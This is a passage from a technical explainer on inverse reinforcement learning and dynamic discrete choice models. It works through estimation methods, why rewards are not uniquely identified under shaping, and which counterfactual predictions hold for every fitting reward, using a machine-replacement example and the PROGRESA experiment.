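The best-known IRL method starts from a different question but reaches the same model. Many decision rules produce the same average features as the expert, for example the same number of replacements. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these rules because it assumes the least beyond the evidence. They measured randomness by *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. A 2008 version also counted the environment's randomness, which biased the result toward taking risks.

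The most random rule is a softmax rule that satisfies the soft Bellman equation, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the features. The method therefore gives the dynamic discrete choice model with Gumbel shocks and leaves only the weights to estimate.

The direction in which to adjust the weights follows from the log loss. For each decision,

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

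Suppose we add these up over a run, discounting each period by another factor of β. On average, the V terms of successive periods cancel, leaving the expert's discounted total reward minus the value of the starting state. When we increase a feature's weight slightly, the expert's total reward changes in proportion to how often that feature occurs in the demonstrations. The value of the starting state changes in proportion to how often the feature occurs under the model's own rule. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

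expert's feature counts − model's feature counts

For the first guess above, c = 1 and k = 4, the discounted counts are as follows, if runs start with new and worn machines in the same proportions as in the log:

| Feature | Operator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Periods running a worn machine | 3.2 | 7.9 |

The model predicts too few replacements, so the next gradient step lowers the replacement cost and raises the cost of running a worn machine. When the model's counts match the expert's, the gradient is zero and the discounted log loss is at its minimum.

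Each step requires solving the soft Bellman equation and then predicting how often the resulting decision rule leads to each state. The original algorithm therefore needs a known transition law and few enough states to enumerate. Later neural-network methods estimate these visit counts from simulated runs. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes.

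### A classifier followed by regressions

The transition law is difficult to estimate when a state has many variables, so more recent methods try to avoid estimating it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this with GenPQR ("Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward"), a method that uses standard prediction tools.

The logarithm of the expert's decision rule is a reward function that explains the expert's behavior. If r(s,a) = log π(a|s), then Σ e^(r(s,a)) = 1 in every state, so the soft value is zero everywhere. Future states then add nothing to the value of an action, and the softmax rule gives back π. A behavioral clone therefore already solves the IRL problem as measured by log loss, but it has no connection to rewards that the analyst knows.

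GenPQR supplies that connection. Suppose the analyst knows the reward g(s) of an anchor action in each state. A classifier first estimates log π(a|s). The program then looks for a function G that satisfies

G(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β × expected G(s′, anchor action)

It begins with G = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition and fits a regression to the results. This gives a new G, and the program repeats the process. With β = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 50 rounds about 0.5% is left, apart from errors in the regressions. The reward is then

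r(s,a) = G(s,a) − G(s, anchor action) + g(s)

If we know a replacement costs the operator 3.65, this procedure returns a running cost of 0 for a new machine and 2.20 for a worn one. The regressions need only recorded next states, not a model of the transition law.

The paper compares GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which in one step uses only the records of the anchor action. Both received the same estimated decision rule, so any difference came from the later steps. With 200 simulated runs and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 runs and a more common anchor action, the errors were much closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR.

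### Log loss with a Bellman-error term

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, combine the two steps in a single objective. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a neural network for Q to minimize the average of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a is the anchor action] × (Bellman error)²

where π_Q is the softmax rule for Q. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The program can calculate it only for the anchor action, because that is the only action whose reward it knows. The first term determines the differences between action values, and the second determines their level.

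The Bellman error contains the expected value of the next state, but each record shows only one next state. Suppose two equally likely next states have values of 0 and 10. Even with the correct Q, using the observed value instead of the average of 5 gives an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 every time, or 20.25 when squared. More data won't remove this error, and training would reduce it by making the values of the next states too similar. Kang and colleagues train a second network to predict the average value of the next state, and subtract β² times that network's squared prediction error to remove the excess. The two networks take turns updating. If each action always leads to the same next state, as in the machine example, the second network is unnecessary.

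Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best solution for linear models and for sufficiently wide neural networks, under further conditions, including that the network can represent the true Q. In their simulations of the bus engine problem, the algorithm did as well as or better than existing methods.

With unlimited data, every solution to their problem minimizes the log loss, but most rules for assigning values that minimize the log loss are not solutions. They conclude that copying is the easier task, and they recommend plain behavioral cloning to anyone who only wants to reproduce the expert's actions.

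| Method | What it minimizes | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Log loss over any rule in the model class | Nothing |
| Nested fixed point | Log loss over rules that are optimal for some reward parameters | A solution of the soft Bellman equation for every guess |
| Hotz and Miller | Log loss over any rule, then over reward parameters | Feature totals computed from the estimated rule and transition law |
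| Maximum causal entropy | Discounted log loss over rules that are optimal for some feature weights | A solution and predicted feature counts at every step |
| GenPQR | Log loss, then squared error in the regressions | A known reward, or average reward, in each state |
| GLADIUS | Log loss plus squared Bellman error | An anchor action with a known reward in each state |

### Why a good copy can be a poor input

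All these methods rely on log loss to learn the differences between action values, and log loss gives little information about rare actions. Suppose the true probability of an action is 1% and the copy's estimate is 2%. The excess log loss is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.98) = 0.003

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Few people would notice such a difference when comparing models. But the log odds change from −4.60 to −3.89, so the inferred difference between the action values is off by 0.70 shock units.

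The effect of a one-point error depends strongly on the true probability:

| True probability | Estimate | Excess log loss | Error in the value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0031 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0077 | 2.41 |

For small errors, an error of x in the value difference adds about p(1 − p)x²/2 to the log loss, where p is the true probability. An excess log loss of 0.003 therefore allows an error of up to about 0.16 for a 50/50 choice, but about 0.8 for an action with a probability of 1%. The error bound for GenPQR is also larger when an action is rare, because the part that comes from the estimated rule is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest choice probability. That part also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β), because errors in the rule accumulate over future periods.

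The machine example shows how future value can enlarge an error. For a more consistent operator, who replaces 1% of new machines and 50% of worn ones, the same calculation as before gives a running cost of 4.60 and a replacement cost of 8.12. If the copy's estimate is 2% instead of 1%, the inferred costs fall to 3.89 and 6.79. The error in the replacement cost is 1.33, almost twice the error in the log odds, because the wrong probability also changes the inferred value of having a new machine next period.

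The amount of data needed also depends on whether one estimates choice probabilities or their log odds. Estimating a probability to within a percentage point takes the most visits when it is 50%. Log odds need the fewest visits at 50%, because their standard error after N visits is about 1/√(N p(1 − p)), where p is the choice probability. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 400 visits for a probability of 50%, about 1,100 for 10% and about 10,000 for 1%.

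To prevent infinite values, analysts often "clip" the estimated probabilities, raising any below a chosen minimum to that minimum. This also limits the value differences they can infer. With two actions and a minimum of 1%, no inferred difference can exceed 4.60, however strongly the expert prefers one action. Fitting Q directly, as GLADIUS does, avoids probabilities of exactly zero, but its log loss is just as flat for rare actions, so the underlying problem remains.

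### Correcting the first-order error

Flexible estimators pool similar states, which causes a systematic error that carries over to any rewards or values computed from their estimates. *Debiased* estimators measure this error on data the model was not trained on and subtract most of it.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) develop such a method in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For a single log probability, their correction is simple. If π̂ is the model's estimate for action a in state s, the corrected estimate is

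log π̂ + average of (1[the expert took a] / π̂ − 1)

where the average is over new visits to s. If π̂ is right, the average is close to zero. If π̂ is 2% and the expert takes the action 1% of the time, the average is 0.01/0.02 − 1 = −0.5. Correcting both actions' probabilities in this way reduces the error in their log odds from 0.70 to 0.19. If the estimate had been 1.2%, the error would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.016. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original one, so the correction works best when the first estimate is already fairly good.

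Van der Laan and colleagues apply the same idea to quantities such as the long-run value of a decision rule. These also depend on the transition law, so the method adds a second correction for errors in the estimated future. Their theory requires the error in the estimated log probabilities to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of recorded runs. This is much slower than the n^(−1/2) rate that the final estimate achieves. For some of the other estimates, only the product of two errors has to shrink quickly, so a good estimate can make up for a poor one.

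The simulations estimated the value of a fixed decision rule and the value an expert could achieve by choosing anew from a restricted set of actions. With 10,000 runs, the correction reduced the average error from 0.082 to 0.014 for the fixed rule and from 0.064 to 0.009 for the expert's new choices. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97% and 94% of the time, respectively. With 2,500 runs, the correction reduced the average error for the fixed rule only from 0.046 to 0.036.

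The correction removes systematic error but not noise. In the simulations, the estimates varied about as much from sample to sample with the correction as without it. The correction divides by the estimated probability of an action, so a single occurrence of an action with a 1% probability gets a weight of 100, and the theory assumes that no probability is close to zero. The value of an action that the expert almost never takes therefore remains hard to estimate.

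The confidence intervals also assume Gumbel shocks, and this assumption matters more for rare actions. If the expert chooses one of two actions 1% of the time, the actions' values differ by 2.5 standard deviations of the shock difference under Gumbel shocks and by 2.3 under normal shocks. If the expert chooses it once in 10,000 times, the values differ by 5.1 and 3.7 standard deviations, respectively.

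## Why do the same decisions fit many reward functions?

An action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows, and an expert's choices depend only on the total. If an operator often replaces worn machines, replacements may be cheap, or a new machine may be worth a lot next period. Either explanation can produce exactly the same decisions, so an analyst cannot work out a unique reward function from the decision rule, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the operator chooses.

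Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this ambiguity for the most common behavioral models in IRL. They point out that someone who only wants to imitate an expert can use an incorrect reward if it helps the imitation, but someone who wants to know what the expert prefers needs the right one. A wrong behavioral model adds further errors, so we assume for now that the softmax model is exactly right.

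### Two probabilities and four rewards

The machine problem has four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The decision rule gives only two independent numbers, the 10% and the 50%. In general, with n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. A longer log makes the estimates of these probabilities more precise but adds no equations.

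The free numbers turn out to be the values of the states. With a shock scale of 1, the earlier formula for log π(a|s) rearranges to

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − 0.9 × V(next state)

If the next state is random, its expected value takes the place of V(next state). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. To see why, pick any two numbers for V(new) and V(worn) and let the formula define the rewards. The action values are then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), and the soft value of each state is

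log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) = V(s) + log Σ π(a|s) = V(s)

because the probabilities add up to one. The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and the softmax rule gives back the 10% and the 50%.

For the machine, the formula gives these four rewards:

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | −0.11 + V(new) − 0.9 × V(worn) |
| New | Replace | −2.30 + 0.1 × V(new) |
| Worn | Keep | −0.69 + 0.1 × V(worn) |
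| Worn | Replace | −0.69 + V(worn) − 0.9 × V(new) |

Three choices of V lead to three quite different accounts of the same operator:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace a new machine | −2.30 | −3.65 | −1.67 |
| Keep a worn machine | −0.69 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Replace a worn machine | −0.69 | −3.65 | +0.53 |
| V(new) | 0 | −13.43 | 6.34 |
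| V(worn) | 0 | −15.04 | 6.93 |

Reward A is the logarithm of the decision rule, which GenPQR takes as its starting point. It sets V to zero in both states.

Reward B uses the costs from the earlier calculation, which assumed that a new machine costs nothing to run and that a replacement costs the same in both states. As before, V(new) − V(worn) = 1.61. Setting the reward for keeping a new machine to zero then gives V(worn) = −15.04.

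Under reward C, keeping a machine costs nothing, whatever its condition. This requires 0.1 × V(worn) = 0.69, so V(worn) is 6.93 and V(new) is 0.11 + 0.9 × 6.93 = 6.34.

Under reward B, the operator replaces worn machines because they are expensive to run. Under reward C, worn machines cost nothing to run, but the operator gains 0.53 from replacing one, perhaps because a dealer pays well for used machines. A worn machine is then worth more than a new one. Under each reward function, keeping a worn machine has the same total value as replacing it (−15.73 under B and 6.24 under C), so the operator does each half the time. No one could tell from a log of this operator's decisions under the present conditions which reward function is correct.

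### Reward shaping

Any two of these rewards differ in a particular way. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add

Φ(s) − β × Φ(next state)

to the reward in every period. This is reward shaping. Cao and colleagues trace it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which showed that it leaves the optimal decision rules of an ordinary Markov decision process unchanged. (That paper uses the opposite sign for the potential.) The reason is that the additions cancel over time. Their discounted total is

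Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁) + β[Φ(s₁) − βΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀)

which depends only on the starting state. The decision maker receives the same total whatever they do.

Suppose the operator receives a subsidy of $100 in every period that starts with a new machine, and pays a surcharge of $90 on every replacement. Each replacement then costs $90 more but brings $100 next period, which is worth $90 today, so the operator has no reason to change any decision. An analyst who sees only the decisions therefore cannot tell whether the subsidy and surcharge exist.

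Reward B is reward A shaped with potentials of −13.43 for a new machine and −15.04 for a worn one. A potential that is the same in every state only adds a constant to every reward. In general, under the softmax model with a given transition law and discount factor, two rewards lead to the same decision rule if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang states this result and credits it to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

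An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less about the reward. For the cost-minimizing operator in the earlier example, the same rule would be optimal for any replacement cost from zero to $2,280, not just $1,900. Changing only the replacement cost is not shaping, so this ambiguity adds to the one from shaping. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every decision rule optimal. The softmax operator's probabilities of 10% and 50% are more informative because they show how much the two actions' values differ, not just which is higher.

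The subsidy and the surcharge cancel only because every replacement leads to a new machine. If the supplier started delivering worn machines, the operator would pay the surcharge without getting the subsidy. Rewards that fit the present decisions equally well can therefore predict different decisions if the transition law changes.

### When inverse reinforcement learning is the same as cloning

Reward A connects the two approaches to learning from an expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that behavioral cloning over a class of decision rules is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning whose candidate reward functions are the logarithms of those rules.

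The theorem concerns min-max IRL, which underlies the maximum causal entropy method. For each candidate reward, min-max IRL computes the highest total of reward plus entropy bonus that any decision rule could achieve. It then subtracts the total reward of the recorded actions and chooses the candidate with the smallest difference.

Now suppose each candidate reward is log p(a|s) for some decision rule p. As with reward A, the soft value of every state is zero, so the highest achievable total is also zero, and the gap for a recorded run is

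0 − Σ log p(aₜ|sₜ)

This is the log loss of p on that run. The two methods therefore give every candidate the same score on every record, however short, so they select the same rule.

For example, suppose the operator keeps a new machine in the first of two periods and replaces a worn one in the second. For the operator's own rule, the log loss and the IRL gap are both 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. For a candidate rule that replaces 20% of new machines and 50% of worn ones, both are 0.92. These scores don't depend on the transition law, although IRL normally needs it.

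The theorem also covers the opposite direction, starting from a class of rewards and the softmax rules they produce. With unlimited data, min-max IRL over the rewards is equivalent to minimizing log loss over those rules. With a finite record, the equivalence holds if the current state and action determine the next state. If the next state is random, the two losses differ by the gap between the value of the observed next states and the expected value of the next state. This gap averages out only over a long record.

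In the random case, min-max IRL can also be easier to compute. Its loss is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The log loss need not be convex in the reward. In a two-period example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find losses of 1.29 and 1.48 for two candidate rewards and a higher loss, 1.64, for the reward halfway between them.

The theorem implies that assuming the expert's decisions come from a reward adds no information unless something restricts the reward. If the reward can take any value for each action in each state, IRL finds a decision rule that cloning could have found and describes it with one of many equivalent rewards.

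Reward B restricts the reward function to two unknown costs, but every pair of replacement probabilities fits some pair of costs. The restriction therefore selects one reward without ruling out any decision rule. If the log recorded 100 levels of wear, and the analyst assumed that the running cost is proportional to wear, two costs would have to fit 100 probabilities. Most decision rules would not fit, so the analyst could learn from the data that the assumption is wrong.

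### Fixing the reward of one action

The decision rule leaves one number per state undetermined, so an analyst can identify the reward function by supplying one number per state. GenPQR and GLADIUS do this with an anchor action whose reward is known in each state, an idea that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. V is then the only unknown in the formula for the anchor's reward. Kang shows that exactly one bounded V satisfies this formula, and that V determines the rewards of all the other actions.

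If the anchor is keeping the machine, with its reward set to zero in both states, the result is reward C. If the anchor is instead replacing the machine, also set to zero, the reward is 3.65 for keeping a new machine and 1.45 for keeping a worn one, which is reward B with 3.65 added to every entry. Depending on the anchor, the analyst therefore concludes either that worn machines are expensive to run or that replacing them is profitable.

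Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. For the same reason, an analyst can't detect a wrong anchor from decisions recorded under a single transition law. If the operator's true reward is B, an analyst who assumes that keeping is free will report a gain of 0.53 from replacing a worn machine, when the operator actually loses 3.65.

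The evidence for the anchor has to come from outside the observed decisions. An invoice may show the price of a replacement, but not how much the operator minds the disruption. If a firm can leave a market permanently and its payoff after leaving is known to be zero, that payoff is a better anchor.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Another approach is to assume that the reward has few unknown parameters, as in reward B. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) analyzes rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The weights are easier to identify when there are fewer features.

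More than one set of weights can fit the same decisions only if changing the weights can have the same effect as shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the IRL loss is flat in the directions that amount to shaping and curved in all others. If the machine problem has a separate feature for each action in each state, the loss is flat in two of the four directions. With reward B's two features, "ran a worn machine" and "made a replacement", it is not flat in any direction.

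Many IRL methods assume that the reward depends only on the state, but this assumption contradicts the data in the machine problem. If the reward does not depend on the action, the operator should care only about which machine comes next. Keeping always leads to a worn machine and replacing always leads to a new one. Under any state-only reward, the operator would therefore replace new and worn machines equally often, rather than at the observed rates of 10% and 50%.

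The same assumption is central to adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. This method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learned decision rule. The classifier's score for a transition from s to s′ contains a reward part g and a shaping part h:

g(s) + β × h(s′) − h(s)

The hope is that h will absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in g. Kang shows that, if training succeeds perfectly, the whole score equals log π(a|s), which an accurate clone already provides. The split between g and h gives the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions:

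- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action leads to a certain next state.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and a chain of shared predecessors links all the states.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The machine problem meets the conditions on the transitions but not the condition on the reward. If g can also depend on the action, all of the ambiguity remains.

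### Observing experts with different futures

Additional evidence can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues show that one can recover a reward function, up to a constant, by observing two experts who share it but have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition laws. Either difference changes the value of the future but not the immediate reward, so comparing the experts' decisions can separate immediate reward from future value.

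Suppose a second operator has the same rewards as the first but ignores the future, and replaces about 2.5% of new machines and 19% of worn ones. With a discount factor of zero, the log odds are simply differences between immediate rewards:

| | Log odds of replacing a new machine | Log odds of replacing a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who ignores the future | −3.65 | −1.45 |
| Original operator (β = 0.9) | −2.20 | 0 |
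| Difference | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The difference must come from the future, so 0.9 × [V(new) − V(worn)] = 1.45, and V(new) exceeds V(worn) by 1.61. Of the three rewards, only B satisfies this. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it affects no choice. The comparison also provides a check, because no single reward could have explained both operators if the difference had not been the same in both states.

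One operator can provide similar evidence if the workshop has to close on a known date. No decisions follow the last period, so the operator's choices then depend only on immediate rewards and the value of the remaining machine. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such choices identify a reward that does not change over time. In the machine example, observing the last two periods is enough. But the analyst must know what the remaining machine is worth and needs records of many closures instead of one long log.

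A change in the transition law can also identify the rewards. If another supplier sometimes delivers worn machines, the decisions of an operator with the same rewards determine those rewards up to a constant, however rare such deliveries are. In practice, the change needs to be large, because if only 1% of delivered machines are worn, the calculation multiplies errors in the estimated log odds by more than 100.

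*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when an expert's decisions in two environments are not enough to identify the reward. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward, because that reward would explain both sets of decisions equally well. Rolland and colleagues turn the condition of Cao and colleagues into a computable test. They build a matrix from the two transition laws and discount factors, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is one less than twice the number of states. The rank is very sensitive to small errors in an estimated transition law, so they derive a separate condition for that case.

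They also prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of both the actions and the rest of the state. If the operator's reward were $1,000 higher in every rainy period, whatever the operator did, no decision would change under any transition law, because the operator cannot affect the rain. The extra $1,000 does not matter for predicting the operator's choices, but it does matter for measuring how well off the operator is.

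All these comparisons assume that the experts have the same reward function and that the analyst knows each expert's discount factor. People who differ in how much they care about the future may well differ in other preferences. In the example, an analyst who wrongly assumed that both operators had the same costs would attribute the whole difference in their decisions to how much they care about the future.

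### Averaging the rewards that remain

Without further evidence, the analyst still has to choose a reward from the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits and hope it is the right one. Others look for the decision rule that performs best under the worst-case reward that fits, an approach that can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The third group averages over the rewards that fit, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

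Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favor some decision rules before the analyst has seen any data, because more of these rewards lead to some rules than to others. They instead set limits on the state values V(s) and on the differences Q(s,a) − V(s), and give equal weight to every reward within those limits. Every decision rule whose probabilities are not too small then has the same weight.

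Under the softmax model, the average reward, or *centroid*, has a simple formula. Every reward that fits the decision rule has the form

log π(a|s) + V(s) − β × expected V(next state)

and the limits allow V to range evenly from −C to C in each state. The V terms therefore average to zero, leaving log π(a|s). The average of all the rewards that fit the operator's decisions is reward A, the logarithm of a perfect behavioral clone.

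This result depends on centering the range of V at zero. An analyst with reason to think that a new machine is worth more than a worn one would center the range elsewhere and get a different average. Lazzati and Metelli use their weighting as a mathematical tool for situations without any other information, and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it.

One experiment tested the average reward on a grid of 100 squares, where an expert could move left, right, up or down, or stay in place. The effects of the four movement actions were then reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right, and the best decision rule for the average reward was computed under the new conditions. In the squares the expert had visited, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions, even though they now led in the opposite direction.

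## What can a reward function predict that a decision rule cannot?

A decision rule predicts what an expert will do as long as the conditions behind the rule stay the same. With a reward function, an analyst can change the conditions, solve the expert's problem again and predict a new rule. Economists call such a prediction a *counterfactual*. Many reward functions fit the same decisions, so some counterfactuals depend on which one the analyst picks. Others are the same for every reward function that fits, so they need no further assumptions about the reward.

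### When a fitted rule stops holding

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a relation fitted to past data is enough for prediction as long as the structure that produced it stays the same, but that predicting the effect of a change in that structure requires knowledge of its parts. Robert Lucas made the argument famous in 1976 with what economists call the Lucas critique. People choose their decision rules in response to government policy, so a new policy leads them to new rules, and a forecast that assumes the old rules will be wrong.

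The machine operator's 10% and 50% depend on the cost of a replacement, how fast machines wear and what the supplier delivers. None of these changed during the logged period, so the log contains no information about how the operator would respond to a change.

A rule can still predict the effect of a change that occurred in the data, if the log recorded it. Rawat and Rust note that analysts can then treat the policy as part of the state, and so as another input to the rule. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, give the example of a college tuition subsidy. Tuition already differs between students, so an analyst can use those differences to estimate the subsidy's effect.

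However, the past changes have to resemble the new one. Suppose the workshop has occasionally received an unexpected, one-period subsidy of 1 on replacements, in units of the shock scale. The subsidy doesn't change the operator's future, so the log odds of replacing rise by exactly 1, and the replacement rates go from 10% and 50% to 23% and 73%. A rule fitted to these records would also predict 23% and 73% for a permanent subsidy, but the softmax model gives only 18% and 67%. The operator has less reason to hurry when the subsidy is permanent, because it will still be available next period. Lucas gave an example of this kind, a tax credit for firms that invest.

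### Two changes to the machine

The three rewards from the previous section all fit the operator's decisions. Reward A is the logarithm of the decision rule. Reward B makes worn machines expensive to run, while reward C makes them free to run but profitable to replace.

Consider two changes. In the first, the operator receives a permanent subsidy of 1 for every replacement. In the second, new machines stop wearing out, so keeping a new machine leads to a new machine next period. Machines that are already worn stay worn until the operator replaces them. The table shows the predicted replacement rates:

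| Basis of the prediction | Subsidy: new | Subsidy: worn | No wear: new | No wear: worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied rule | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Reward A | 18% | 67% | 10% | 50% |
| Reward B | 18% | 67% | 2.5% | 85% |
| Reward C | 18% | 67% | 16% | 28% |

All three rewards predict the same response to the subsidy. They differ only by shaping, which adds the same discounted total whatever the operator does, and this still holds under the subsidy because the subsidy does not change where each action leads. The copied rule predicts no response to the subsidy.

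When new machines stop wearing out, the shaping terms no longer cancel. A new machine now leads to a new machine whether it is kept or replaced, so only the immediate rewards matter. Replacing a new machine earns less than keeping it by 2.20 under A, 3.65 under B and 1.67 under C, which gives the replacement probabilities of 10%, 2.5% and 16%.

The operator's choice for a worn machine still depends on future payoffs. Under reward B, one replacement ends the running costs, so the operator replaces 85% of worn machines. Under reward C, a worn machine has become rare and the operator can sell it only once, so the operator usually keeps it until a period when the private shocks favor selling.

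Reward A, log π, reproduces the copied rule under any transition law. Its exponentials are the expert's choice probabilities, which add up to one in every state, so its soft value is zero wherever the actions lead. An agent with this reward therefore takes each action exactly as often as the expert did, which is why van der Laan and colleagues call log π a "pseudo-reward". This also explains why the agent in Lazzati and Metelli's grid experiment kept trying to repeat the expert's movements after their effects had been reversed. The agent's choices do change when the subsidy is added, because the exponentials of the rewards then no longer sum to one.

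Even the right reward function is useful here only if it stays the same when conditions change. The profit in reward C might come from a dealer who buys used machines, and that dealer would probably change the price once machines stopped wearing out. The Lucas critique would then apply to the reward as well.

### Which predictions are the same for every reward that fits?

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when all the rewards that fit an expert's decisions lead to the same prediction. They call such a counterfactual identified. The intuition is that the decisions reveal how the discounted payoff of always taking one action compares with that of always taking another, but not how large either payoff is. These are the totals for an operator who starts with a new machine, leaving out the private shocks:

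| Reward | Always keep | Always replace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −23.0 | 16.7 |
| B | −19.8 | −36.5 | 16.7 |
| C | 0 | −16.7 | 16.7 |

A permanent subsidy of 1 adds 10 to each total in the third column, so the three differences remain equal. If new machines stop wearing out, the totals for always keeping become −1.1, 0 and 0. The differences are then 22.0, 36.5 and 16.7, so the predictions differ.

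The general results cover most changes that economists study:

| Change | Same prediction from every reward that fits? |
|---|---|
| Add an amount known in advance to any payoffs | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action | Yes, if the remaining actions lead where they did before |
| Add an action | Only if its payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of the existing ones |
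| Change one action's payoffs by a percentage | No |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for only one of two actions | No |
| Change the transition law | Only in special cases |

The analyst knows the amount of a subsidy of 1 beforehand, but has to calculate the amount of a 50% subsidy from the estimated reward. Suppose that the government offers to halve the payoff of every replacement, covering half of any net cost and taking half of any net gain. Under reward B, this is worth 1.82 per replacement, and the predicted replacement rates are 29% for new machines and 78% for worn ones. Under reward C, it halves a loss of 1.67 on new machines and a profit of 0.53 on worn ones, and the predicted rates are 23% and 48%. Compared with no subsidy, the operator would replace worn machines much more often under reward B and slightly less often under reward C.

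Kalouptsidi and colleagues find this problem in Rust's study of bus engines. They show that the effect of a percentage increase in replacement costs cannot be predicted from the bus company's decisions alone, even in a simplified model where an engine is either new or old. Rust's forecasts of how many engines the company would replace at other costs therefore rest partly on his assumptions that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage and that the operating cost of a new engine is zero.

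A correct assumption about the form of the reward can make more predictions possible. Many studies include profit in a firm's payoff and assume a formula relating it to market conditions that no single firm can influence. If those conditions vary enough, the firm's decisions identify the formula's coefficients, though not fixed costs such as the cost of entering the market. If the formula is accurate, an analyst can then predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand, even though this changes the transition law.

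Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a model of American farmland to show how much the choice of reward function can matter. Each period, a field's owner decides whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model by Paul Scott set some switching costs to zero because there was little evidence on their size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure the value of each state, and these prices implied that those costs were not zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, as a fertilizer tax would cause, and some of these responses were in opposite directions.

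When the rewards lead to different predictions, an analyst can report the range of predictions instead of choosing one. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for calculating such ranges. Without wear, the log odds of the operator replacing a new machine are −2.20 − 0.9 × [V(new) − V(worn)], with V taken from before the change. This difference in value could be any number, so the replacement rate could be anything between 0% and 100%. If the analyst assumes only that a new machine was worth at least as much as a worn one, the rate can be at most 10%, which would rule out reward C.

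### Forecasting an experiment in Mexico

Researchers have tested few forecasts of this kind against a randomized experiment. One exception is a forecast about PROGRESA, a program that the Mexican government began in 1997 to pay poor rural families for sending their children to school. To evaluate the program, officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to receive it first and used the other 186 as a control group.

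Todd and Wolpin built a model in which a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children will go to school, work or stay at home. They estimated it using only families who had received no payments, which were the control group and the treatment group before the program started. Then they used the model to predict what the treatment group would do once the payments began.

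No family in these data had been paid for school attendance, so a fitted decision rule would have had no input for the payment. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. Suppose a family has income y, a child who could earn w, and an offered payment of s if the child attends school. The family ends up with y + s if the child attends and y + w if the child works. A family with no offered payment, an income of y + s and a child who could earn w − s faces the same two amounts. If parents care only about the total amount of money, differences in wages and incomes can therefore substitute for the missing differences in payments.

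In 1998, predicted and actual attendance among treated children aged 12 to 15 differed by less than one percentage point. The two figures were 74.9% and 74.4% for girls, and 77.1% and 76.3% for boys. This is a weaker test than it looks, because most of these children would have attended anyway. The change in attendance is a harder one:

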